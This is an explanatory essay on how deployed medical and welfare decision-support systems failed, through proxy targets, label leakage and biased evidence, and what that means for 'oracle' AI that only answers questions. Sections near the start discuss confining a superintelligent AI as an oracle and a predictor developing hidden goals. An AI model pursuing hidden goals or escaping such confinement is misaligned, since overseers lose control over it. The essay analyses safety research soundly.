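# Failures of deployed decision-support systems and what they imply for the safety of oracle AI

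## Decision-support systems and the idea of an AI that only answers questions

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, warning or recommendation and leaves the action to that person. Hospitals use such systems to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse, welfare agencies use them to flag claims for review, and insurers use them to estimate how long someone will need care. In AI safety research, an oracle is a far more ambitious version of the same idea, an advanced AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Some researchers have proposed oracles as a safer way to use very capable AI than agents, which choose actions to bring about outcomes.

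Unlike superintelligent oracles, many advisory software systems are available to study, and some have given advice that harmed people. These failures are relevant to the oracle proposal because the systems were supposed only to give advice.

### Advisers, oracles and agents

Regulators have to decide in practice where advice ends and decision begins. US law exempts some medical software from regulation as a device if it meets four criteria, which the US Food and Drug Administration lists in its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not process medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work on medical information, such as a patient's records or published clinical guidelines, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation,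 so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendation.

The FDA accepts software whose recommendations inform or influence a professional's decision, but not software meant to "replace or direct" the professional's judgment. In one of its examples, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the agency still regulates it as a device. A plausible reason is that a doctor with a day to act has much less time to check the prediction before relying on it.

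The maker of decision-support software may intend for clinicians to review its recommendations independently, but a hospital can staff its wards so thinly that nobody has time to do so. Defining an oracle AI as a system that "only answers questions" leaves a similar gap, because the definition describes the system without specifying what people do with its answers.

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, helps clarify the other boundary, between oracle and agent. It treats agency as a matter of degree along three lines: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others) and intelligence. For example, a weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. In these terms, an oracle has a great deal of intelligence and a single affordance, giving answers.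 A hospital warning system has the same affordance but much less intelligence.

Goals are harder to classify. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a classifier that learns only to match its data has no preference about the world, but one whose designers artificially double the weight on one class does. Developers of medical warnings have good reason to do something similar, since missing a sick patient usually does more harm than a false alarm. So even simple advisory software can have a slight bias that someone introduced deliberately.

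An oracle would also have a broader scope than a warning system, because it would take any question its users asked, including ones nobody had asked before. A warning system answers one question many thousands of times, and its developers can compare the answers with what happened.

### The safety claim

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) sets out the standard case for oracles. It starts from the premise that nothing obvious stops AI from exceeding human intelligence. The paper argues that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future, and that its designers may have given it the wrong goals. Getting the goals right in general has proved much harder than people expected. Designers might therefore settle for a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and add further controls around it.

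"Thinking Inside the Box: Controlling and Using an Oracle AI" concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. An unrestricted AI is a rather frightening standard of comparison, so being safer than one does not assure that any particular oracle would be safe to consult.

Building an oracle also requires a definition of an accurate answer, because a designer who trains a machine to answer accurately has to specify how its answers are scored. A good definition is hard to write. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug works. Whoever answers has to decide which patients to count, over how many years, what to compare the drug with, and how much benefit amounts to "working". A complete answer would run to thousands of pages, and a short one leaves things out, so it can mislead the reader even if every sentence in it is true.

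LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system named Scientist AI that draws on earlier oracle research. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the system's core as a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero (2026) announced that in September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the work. The organisation had set out a formal safety case two months earlier. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument addresses only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, and does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

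That leaves a wide range of systems, including advisory software already in use. Today's risk scores have few ways to act and barely any goals. If danger came only from agency, they should be nearly harmless.

### From question to outcome

All advice, whether from a person or a machine, goes through six steps. For example, the managers of a hypothetical hospital want to know which patients are about to develop a dangerous infection.

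1. Question. Somebody has to turn that wish into a target, the quantity the system will predict. Records do not contain "about to become dangerously ill". They contain diagnosis codes, prescriptions and bills, so the developers choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing people want to know. If the proxy and the wish come apart, the system can answer the wrong question very well.
2. Evidence and model. The developers fit a model to past patients. The records may have holes in them, or describe patients unlike the ones now on the ward.
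3. Answer. The system produces a score, an alarm or a paragraph of text. People chose the threshold for the alarm and the wording of the text, and some of those people may gain from one answer rather than another.
4. Reader. A nurse sees the alarm, or sees that there is none, and gives it some weight. Too much weight is overtrust.
5. Action. The nurse calls a doctor, or does nothing. In some organisations the advice goes straight through at this point because no one is really free to depart from it, and then the advice has become the decision.
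6. Outcome. The patient falls ill or does not. What happens depends partly on the warning, since a warning that leads to early treatment may prevent the very infection it predicted. The outcome then goes into the records, where it becomes evidence for the next version of the model.

Each of the main causes of failure fits naturally at one stage, from choosing the question to acting on the answer, though some affect more than one. Commercial or political interests can influence which question is asked as easily as how the answer is worded, and a prediction that changes its own outcome does so because someone reads it and acts on it.

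An AI confined to answering questions does not carry out the action, but the other steps on this path remain. Someone still has to frame the question and find evidence, a person still reads the result, and any action taken still has consequences. Whatever has gone wrong at those steps with simple software could also go wrong with an oracle.

### Measuring how good an answer is

In *Pros and Cons of Buying an Oracular AI System* (2017), Federico Cabitza applied the term "oracular" to medical decision aids that give very accurate responses with little or no explanation. He defined "very accurate" as no more than one error in 20. That standard is almost worthless for a rare condition, as a small calculation shows.

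Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will develop an infection. Its decision-support system flags 16 of those 20. It also flags 98 of the 980 who will not, or one in ten.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will develop the infection | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Will not | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags: 16 out of 20, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 16 out of 114, or about 14%. Six alarms in every seven are false. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system treats each uninfected patient fairly well, but there are 49 of them for every infected one, and a small error rate on a very large group produces more alarms than a high success rate on a tiny one. In general,

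positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who will develop the condition and the false-alarm rate is the share of the others whom the system flags. Here that gives 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 0.14. Move the same system to a ward where 200 patients in 1,000 develop the infection and it will flag 160 true cases and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 67%. The software is identical in both places.

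The system makes 102 errors in 1,000, so it fails the standard of one error in 20. A system that never flags anybody makes 20 errors in 1,000, or one in 50, and passes despite missing every infection.

An alarm with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. A flag in this example raises a patient's chance of infection from 2% to 14%, which may be well worth having if it prompts a nurse to take a second look. But if every flagged patient gets a powerful drug with serious side effects, 98 people without an infection will receive it. The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the reader does in response, and accuracy figures don't include that.

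Developers often report a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The hospital has 20 × 980 = 19,600 possible pairs of one patient who will develop the infection and one who will not. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the first patient gets the higher score in 17,640 of those pairs. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it does not depend on where the hospital sets its alarm threshold or on how rare the infection is. That makes it useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how a model will perform on the ward. A model with an AUROC of 0.9 could produce the table above. With a lower threshold, the same model might catch 19 of the 20 infections but raise 294 false alarms, reducing the positive predictive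 value to 6%.

Calibration, the last of these measures, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated system gives a 10% risk, about one in ten should develop the infection. A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a fault tripled every stated risk in a system whose risks were all low, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but the hospital would prepare for 60 infections and see 20. A system can also be calibrated without ranking patients at all. If it gives every patient a 2% risk, it matches the overall frequency exactly but does not distinguish between patients. Calibration is a natural requirement for an oracle that reports probabilities, but it is not sufficient.

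All four measures compare the answer with the target. They don't cover whether the target was the right one or what happens after the answer appears on the screen. Learning about both requires looking at what happened when people used the systems.

### How the failures came to light

Much of the evidence comes from people who were looking for failures or had been harmed by them. Some cases come from audits, in which researchers with access to the records compare a system's past outputs with what happened to the patients or claimants. Others come from lawsuits, which can force a company or an agency to hand over manuals, emails and error rates, although a complaint contains one side's allegations until a court rules on them. Public inquiries can compel officials to testify, typically after years of complaints. Insiders who think something is wrong leak documents to journalists, but they choose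 what to leak.

Internal documents and audits are useful for showing how a failure happened. A memo can show who picked the target and why, and a patient-level audit can show that the alarm came after the doctor had already started treatment. With enough documents, an investigator can trace the advice from start to finish and find the step where it went wrong. One well-documented case is enough to establish that a mechanism is real. When the same mechanism appears in a hospital in one country and a benefits office in another, it is hard to attribute it to one bad vendor.

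The failure rate of deployed decision-support systems is unknown because nobody knows how many are in use. Twelve documented failures would mean that 30% had failed if 40 systems were in use, but only 0.03% if there were 40,000. The documented cases are also a biased sample. Systems that work well seldom attract an inquiry, which makes advisory software look worse than it is. But some failures go uncounted because they leave no trace, as when a patient never receives an alarm and the family never learns that one was possible, and this makes the software look better than it is.

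Documented failures rarely come with a fair comparison. Doctors and caseworkers made mistakes before they had software, so a record of harm under a system does not show how much harm there would have been without it. Measuring the difference requires a trial that assigns some wards or offices to use the system and others to carry on as before. The best-documented failures also tend to involve older and simpler models than the ones now on sale, because a system has to be in use for a while before anyone can audit it or sue over it.

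## Systems that answered the wrong question

Misspecification is a gap between what people want to know and what a system is built to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to judge its quality of care. No database records quality of care, so the hospital counts readmissions instead. Readmissions fall when care improves, but they also fall when patients die at home.

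A decision-support system is misspecified when the target it predicts differs from what its user needs to know. Inaccuracy is a separate problem, a gap between the prediction and the target. A model could forecast readmissions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 and flawless calibration, and still mislead a manager who reads its output as a forecast of bad care. More data and a better model reduce inaccuracy but don't correct misspecification. Systems without machine learning can have the same fault. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, used a person's average income as a proxy for what they had earned in each fortnight.

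*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) formalizes the problem using an ideal target, Y\*, that nobody can observe. Developers usually have several reasonable proxies for it, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, but they commonly pick one and measure the model's errors against it as if it were Y\*. A model can do well on Y₁ largely because it predicts Ỹ, a quantity it ought not to be predicting, such as a person's race or some different outcome. Testing against Y₁ alone will not reveal this.

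Developers have practical reasons for choosing proxies. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. They wanted a target that was valid, simple, portable and predictable, and that took few resources to use. When a candidate target was too hard to predict, some swapped it for another. That is sensible if the first target was mostly noise. But the swap also raises the model's score, and somebody who sees only the final score can't tell whether the developers improved the model or changed the question.

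### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors often miss them. Epic Systems makes medical-records software that serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. In 2018 the company released a model meant to warn of sepsis early, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

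The first version is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each item it takes from a patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small so the model does not fit chance patterns in its training data. Epic developed the model on records from three healthcare organisations, and the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggests raising an alert at a score between five and eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six.

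*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute, IHPI, describes two very important choices Epic made in defining what its model would predict. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing habits differ between hospitals and even between departments. It also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model's inputs included antibiotics.

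A nurse wants to know which patients are developing sepsis that nobody has noticed. The model's target was closer to which patients a doctor would treat, and the hospital would bill, for sepsis. The answers are the same for most patients, so the model could look accurate, but they differ for patients whose sepsis doctors miss, for whom a warning would be most useful.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large independent test of Epic's model, covering 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. The researchers replaced Epic's definition of sepsis with one closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found sepsis in 2,552 stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed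 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Only 843 of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Of the patients in those 843 stays, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with alerts.

### Performance before doctors suspect sepsis

Label leakage occurs when a model uses data that already reveal the answer. Here it could happen when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, the score rises and the software raises an alert. An hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In a test on old records, the alert counts as a successful early warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before it appeared.

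Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance came from such late predictions. They scored the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time using a shorter stretch of the stay. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood of very sick patients) as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

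| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that a doctor suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The impressive results in the top row include alerts about patients who already had sepsis. In the bottom row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Its positive predictive value there is about 4.9%, the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so a patient it flagged was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random.

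The middle row is the usual way to test such a model, but the timing makes it unfair. In 85% of the sepsis stays, a doctor had ordered at least one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotic orders came a median of 55 minutes before that point. Of the four kinds of order, blood cultures affected the result most. Cutting off the predictions at the first culture lowered the AUROC to 0.53, while cutting them off at the first order for fluids barely changed it. Doctors often order a culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, whereas they give fluids for many reasons.

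Leakage does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Records also contain less information early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 suggests that more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early. The rest is probably leakage. The cut-off may also be a little too strict, because US quality rules reward hospitals for treating sepsis early, so some lactate tests may be routine rather than a sign that anyone suspected sepsis. These results come from one academic medical centre.

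### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 results. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that each hospital has to tune the model before use. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed more cases and left the AUROC unchanged. Epic also said that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. This argument is better because it at least concerns the question the hospital was asking. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

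There is also evidence that the first version helped patients. In a randomized study in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the model's warnings. Epic (2021) cited the study in the model's favour. An alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion may still get a pharmacist to hurry, so a system can do some good even if it answers the wrong question. But other hospitals may not see the same benefit. One evaluation that Kamran and colleagues cite found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

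The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

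Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them. Hospitals can refit it to their own patients. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company also changed its definition of sepsis to match an international consensus. That definition, Sepsis-3, requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. In practice, researchers infer the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics.

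The new version of Epic's sepsis model is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers kept only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Epic seems to have fixed most of the leakage. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

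The new target also misses some cases. Researchers identify Sepsis-3 cases by cultures and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treats is recorded as not having it. If the model warns about that patient, the warning counts as a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their data left out untreated cases. Such a test therefore cannot measure how well the model finds patients whom doctors miss altogether.

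The choice of sepsis definition also changes how good the model appears. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital system. They then evaluated the same scores for the same patients against three common definitions. Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, yielded 5,832 cases, an AUROC of 0.89 and a median warning of 3.4 hours. The federal definition for hospital quality reporting yielded 2,366 cases, an AUROC of 0.94 and a median warning of 4.5 hours. The CDC's surveillance definition yielded 3,881 cases, an AUROC of 0.85 and a median warning of 1.4 hours. The researchers saw no significant loss of performance before treatment began, although on Sepsis-3 the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the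 first lactate order.

Even with the definition fixed, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The first used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. This is close to the standard method, and it gave an AUROC of 0.86. The second tested at each hour of the stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. It gave an AUROC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second approach is closer to a nurse's situation, since a nurse looking at an alert does not know whether the score will be the highest of the stay. The drop was much smaller in the four-system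 study, where each hospital had refitted the model to its own patients, which the Boston hospitals had not done.

### Cost in place of need

Unlike the sepsis model, which had a flawed target and leaky inputs, the model in the second case had a flawed target but otherwise worked well. US health systems run care-management programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial software to decide who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with unusually full access to its inputs, its outputs and the quantity it predicted.

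The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. The manufacturer measured need by cost, and trained the model to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was therefore a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit. Spending seems a reasonable choice because sick people use more care, insurers record every payment, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. An actuarial comparison evaluated ten leading products by how accurately they predicted cost.

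The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated on average $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several reasons, including barriers such as transport and work, discrimination, and a distrust of the health system with well-documented historical causes. Because less was spent on Black patients who were equally sick, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients.

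To estimate the effect on places, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which would not be known in advance, so the figure measures the size of the gap and does not predict what better software would achieve.

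A more realistic test was to train new models on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by risk when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. All three models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so a comparison of overall accuracy would have shown little difference between them, even though the Black share of the highest-risk group varied almost twofold.

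Doctors reviewed patients with scores below the automatic threshold, but this did little to correct the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Changing the target did far more. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, keeping the same inputs and training method, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

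### Whether a more capable system would infer what people meant

The simplicity of the software may explain some of these failures. A logistic regression fits whatever labels its developers supply and cannot detect whether they suit the purpose. A highly capable AI would presumably understand that a hospital asking about sepsis risk wants to find patients nobody has treated yet, and it could ask about anything unclear.

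This objection is partly right. Language models accept questions in ordinary words, so users no longer have to use a target that a developer chose years earlier for someone else. If asked to design a care-management score, the models also have enough general knowledge to point out that spending understates illness among people with poor access to doctors. Failures in which people knew what they wanted but expressed it clumsily should become rarer.

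However, leakage may get harder to remove. Dutta and colleagues note that language models can extract information from doctors' and nurses' notes that older models could not use, such as a patient's confusion or a doctor's suspicion of infection. A developer can easily delete antibiotics from the inputs of a regression, but hints of what a doctor already thinks are spread throughout the notes, and a more capable model will pick up more of them.

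A model can also understand a request without being trained to fulfil it. Suppose developers train a very capable model on insurance records and reward it for accurate forecasts of spending. The model may have enough information to work out that the hospital cares about illness, but its training would still reward the best forecast of spending, and greater capability would improve that forecast. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". An oracle's designers would face the same problem on a larger scale, since they have to define an accurate answer before they can reward one.

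The problem is harder when users have not settled what they are asking. The three definitions of sepsis exist because researchers, regulators and public-health officials need different things, and none was written to tell a doctor when to start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start treatment. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases are not many, and clinicians filling in a survey about sepsis are probably more alert to it than they would be on a busy ward. Still, seven hours is long by the standards of these models. In two of the four health systems that tested Epic's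 second version, the median correct alert came only 1.9 and 4.2 hours before onset, by which time the surveyed clinicians would typically have begun treatment.

A capable oracle could list the definitions of sepsis for a hospital, estimate how many patients each would flag and how early, and ask which one the hospital wants. Treating patients earlier prevents some deaths from sepsis but gives antibiotics to more people who don't have it. The hospital has to decide how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics to accept for one earlier treatment, and if its doctors disagree, there is no settled intention for the oracle to infer.

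## Gaps in the evidence behind an answer

Even when a hospital has settled on the right question, its records may not provide enough evidence to answer it. They may contain no similar cases, or similar cases in which past treatment changed the outcome. Conditions may have changed since the records were made, and some entries that look like facts may be opinions.

Ordinary testing rarely exposes these gaps. Developers usually fit the model to part of their data and check its predictions against the rest. Both parts come from the same records, so they have the same gaps. A model can pass with an excellent AUROC and good calibration, then fail on kinds of patients missing from the records. An oracle would encounter such gaps more often than a sepsis alarm does, since its users could ask about anything.

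### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was IBM software that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to train it, and a few years later IBM began selling it in Asia. In 2018, in reply to a damaging leak, IBM said that 230 hospitals were using its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients (quoted in Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*).

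*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), by the medical news site STAT, reported on leaked portions of two slide presentations from the summer of 2017. In them, Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, largely blamed Watson's training for the unsafe and incorrect recommendations. Watson had learned from "synthetic" patients invented by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, with treatment recommendations from one or two doctors per type of cancer. For the eight cancers listed in the slides, the number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. IBM chose these numbers without statistical advice.

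Those are small numbers for a disease as varied as cancer. Seven yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether they have kidney disease or have had chemotherapy, make 128 combinations, more than the number of Watson's ovarian cancer cases. Ten such facts make 1,024, more than the number of lung cancer cases. Most real patients would differ in some way from every patient the doctors had invented.

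One slide described a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab. The recommendation did not account for a prominent warning on bevacizumab's label that the drug can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

Watson's training cases also recorded opinion as fact. Because the patients were invented, they had no treatment outcomes to record, so the "correct answer" for each case was whatever the specialist preferred. According to the slides, these preferences departed from national treatment guidelines, sometimes because of an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of biomedical data science, told STAT that buyers believed they were getting the consensus of the whole cancer centre when they were getting that of a small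 part of it. IBM's own product information from February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases".

Doctors in other countries complained that the advice often did not suit their patients. Local doctors' agreement with Watson varied widely. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) reported that a panel of specialists in Bengaluru, India, agreed with it on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee et al., 2018) found that 49% of 656 colon cancer patients at a South Korean hospital had received a treatment that Watson recommended. The studies covered different cancers, and the Indian one also counted treatments that Watson listed for consideration, so the country explains at most part of the difference.

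Even a fair comparison would have been of limited use, because agreement rates only compare one opinion with another. If a doctor in Incheon disagrees with a program trained in New York, the doctor may be out of date, or the program may not account for which drugs the local insurer pays for. Both may also be wrong when they agree. Finding out which opinion is better for patients requires following the patients.

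IBM replied that the leak was not "an accurate or timely representation" of the product and that its 11 software releases in the past year had included national guidelines for several cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding patient was part of a system test and that no real patient had received the recommendation. Morris wrote that no patients were harmed, but the evidence supports only STAT's more limited statement that the documents did not mention any harm.

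The cancer centre also defended the invented cases. It said its developers had started with historical patients in 2014, but cancer treatment changes so fast that a system trained on old records would learn outdated treatments. Inventing up-to-date patients addressed this reasonable concern, but it left the developers with few cases and no outcomes. Norden proposed in the slides that IBM either add many more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum, or start from standard guidelines and adapt them to each location.

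### The asthma rule

Records of real patients include outcomes, but those outcomes depend on what doctors did. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and elsewhere wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper et al., 1997) compared eight models on 14,199 adults admitted to US hospitals with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. The models did well and differed little. For seven of the eight, the death rate among the tenth of patients rated safest was about 0.5% or lower.

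One of the methods produced if-then rules that a doctor could read. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana describes asking the project's doctors about the rule. They said the pattern was probably real, because people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often put them straight into intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

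To see how this produces the false rule, suppose a group of hospitals has treated 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom had asthma.

| Patients | Care they received | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 9,000 | 990 | 11% |
| With asthma | Intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| With asthma | Ordinary ward | 100 | 20 | 20% |

On an ordinary ward, patients with asthma die almost twice as often as the others. But a model that predicts risk at the hospital door cannot use the later treatment as an input. It sees 1,000 patients with asthma and 65 deaths:

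P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

The model therefore learns that asthma cuts the risk of death from 11% to 6.5%. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would confirm this, because doctors would still send patients with asthma to intensive care and about 6.5% would still die. The prediction is accurate and well calibrated as long as nobody acts on it. If the hospitals trusted it and moved the 900 to an ordinary ward, where 20% die, they would lose 180 patients instead of 45. They might lose more, since doctors had probably sent the sickest patients to intensive care. The table has no row for patients sent home, although the model's users wanted to send the safest patients there.

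The problem here is in the data, so an honest predictor with no goals of its own would give the same answer. Caruana points out that 6.5% is exactly the number an insurer would want when forecasting deaths under current care. Someone deciding whom to admit instead needs to know the patient's chance of dying if sent home.

Cooper and colleagues knew that their database contained only hospital patients, and that they therefore had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption is false for patients with asthma. The cleanest test would be to send patients home at random, but that would be unethical because some would die for lack of treatment. The researchers instead proposed a trial that would give the prediction tool to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

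More records of the same kind would not have helped much. When the researchers trained a neural network on samples of different sizes, its errors stopped falling noticeably after about 3,000 of the 9,847 patients available for training. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the 6.5% but no more information about what happens at home.

The researchers never used the neural network on real patients, although it was the most accurate model. On one set of patients it had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, though on the 14,199 patients its lead was only about 0.02. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they could not see what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnancy, which might also lead to intensive treatment and so look protective. The researchers chose logistic regression for the trial. It had learned the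 asthma rule too, but as a single weight, which they could set to zero or reverse.

Their caution was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted the same records with a newer kind of model that adds up one graph for each input and a few for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect every part. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana later added heart disease. Earlier and more aggressive treatment probably explains all of these patterns. The rule-learning program of the 1990s had not found the ones for chest pain and heart disease, so the researchers had not known to look for them.

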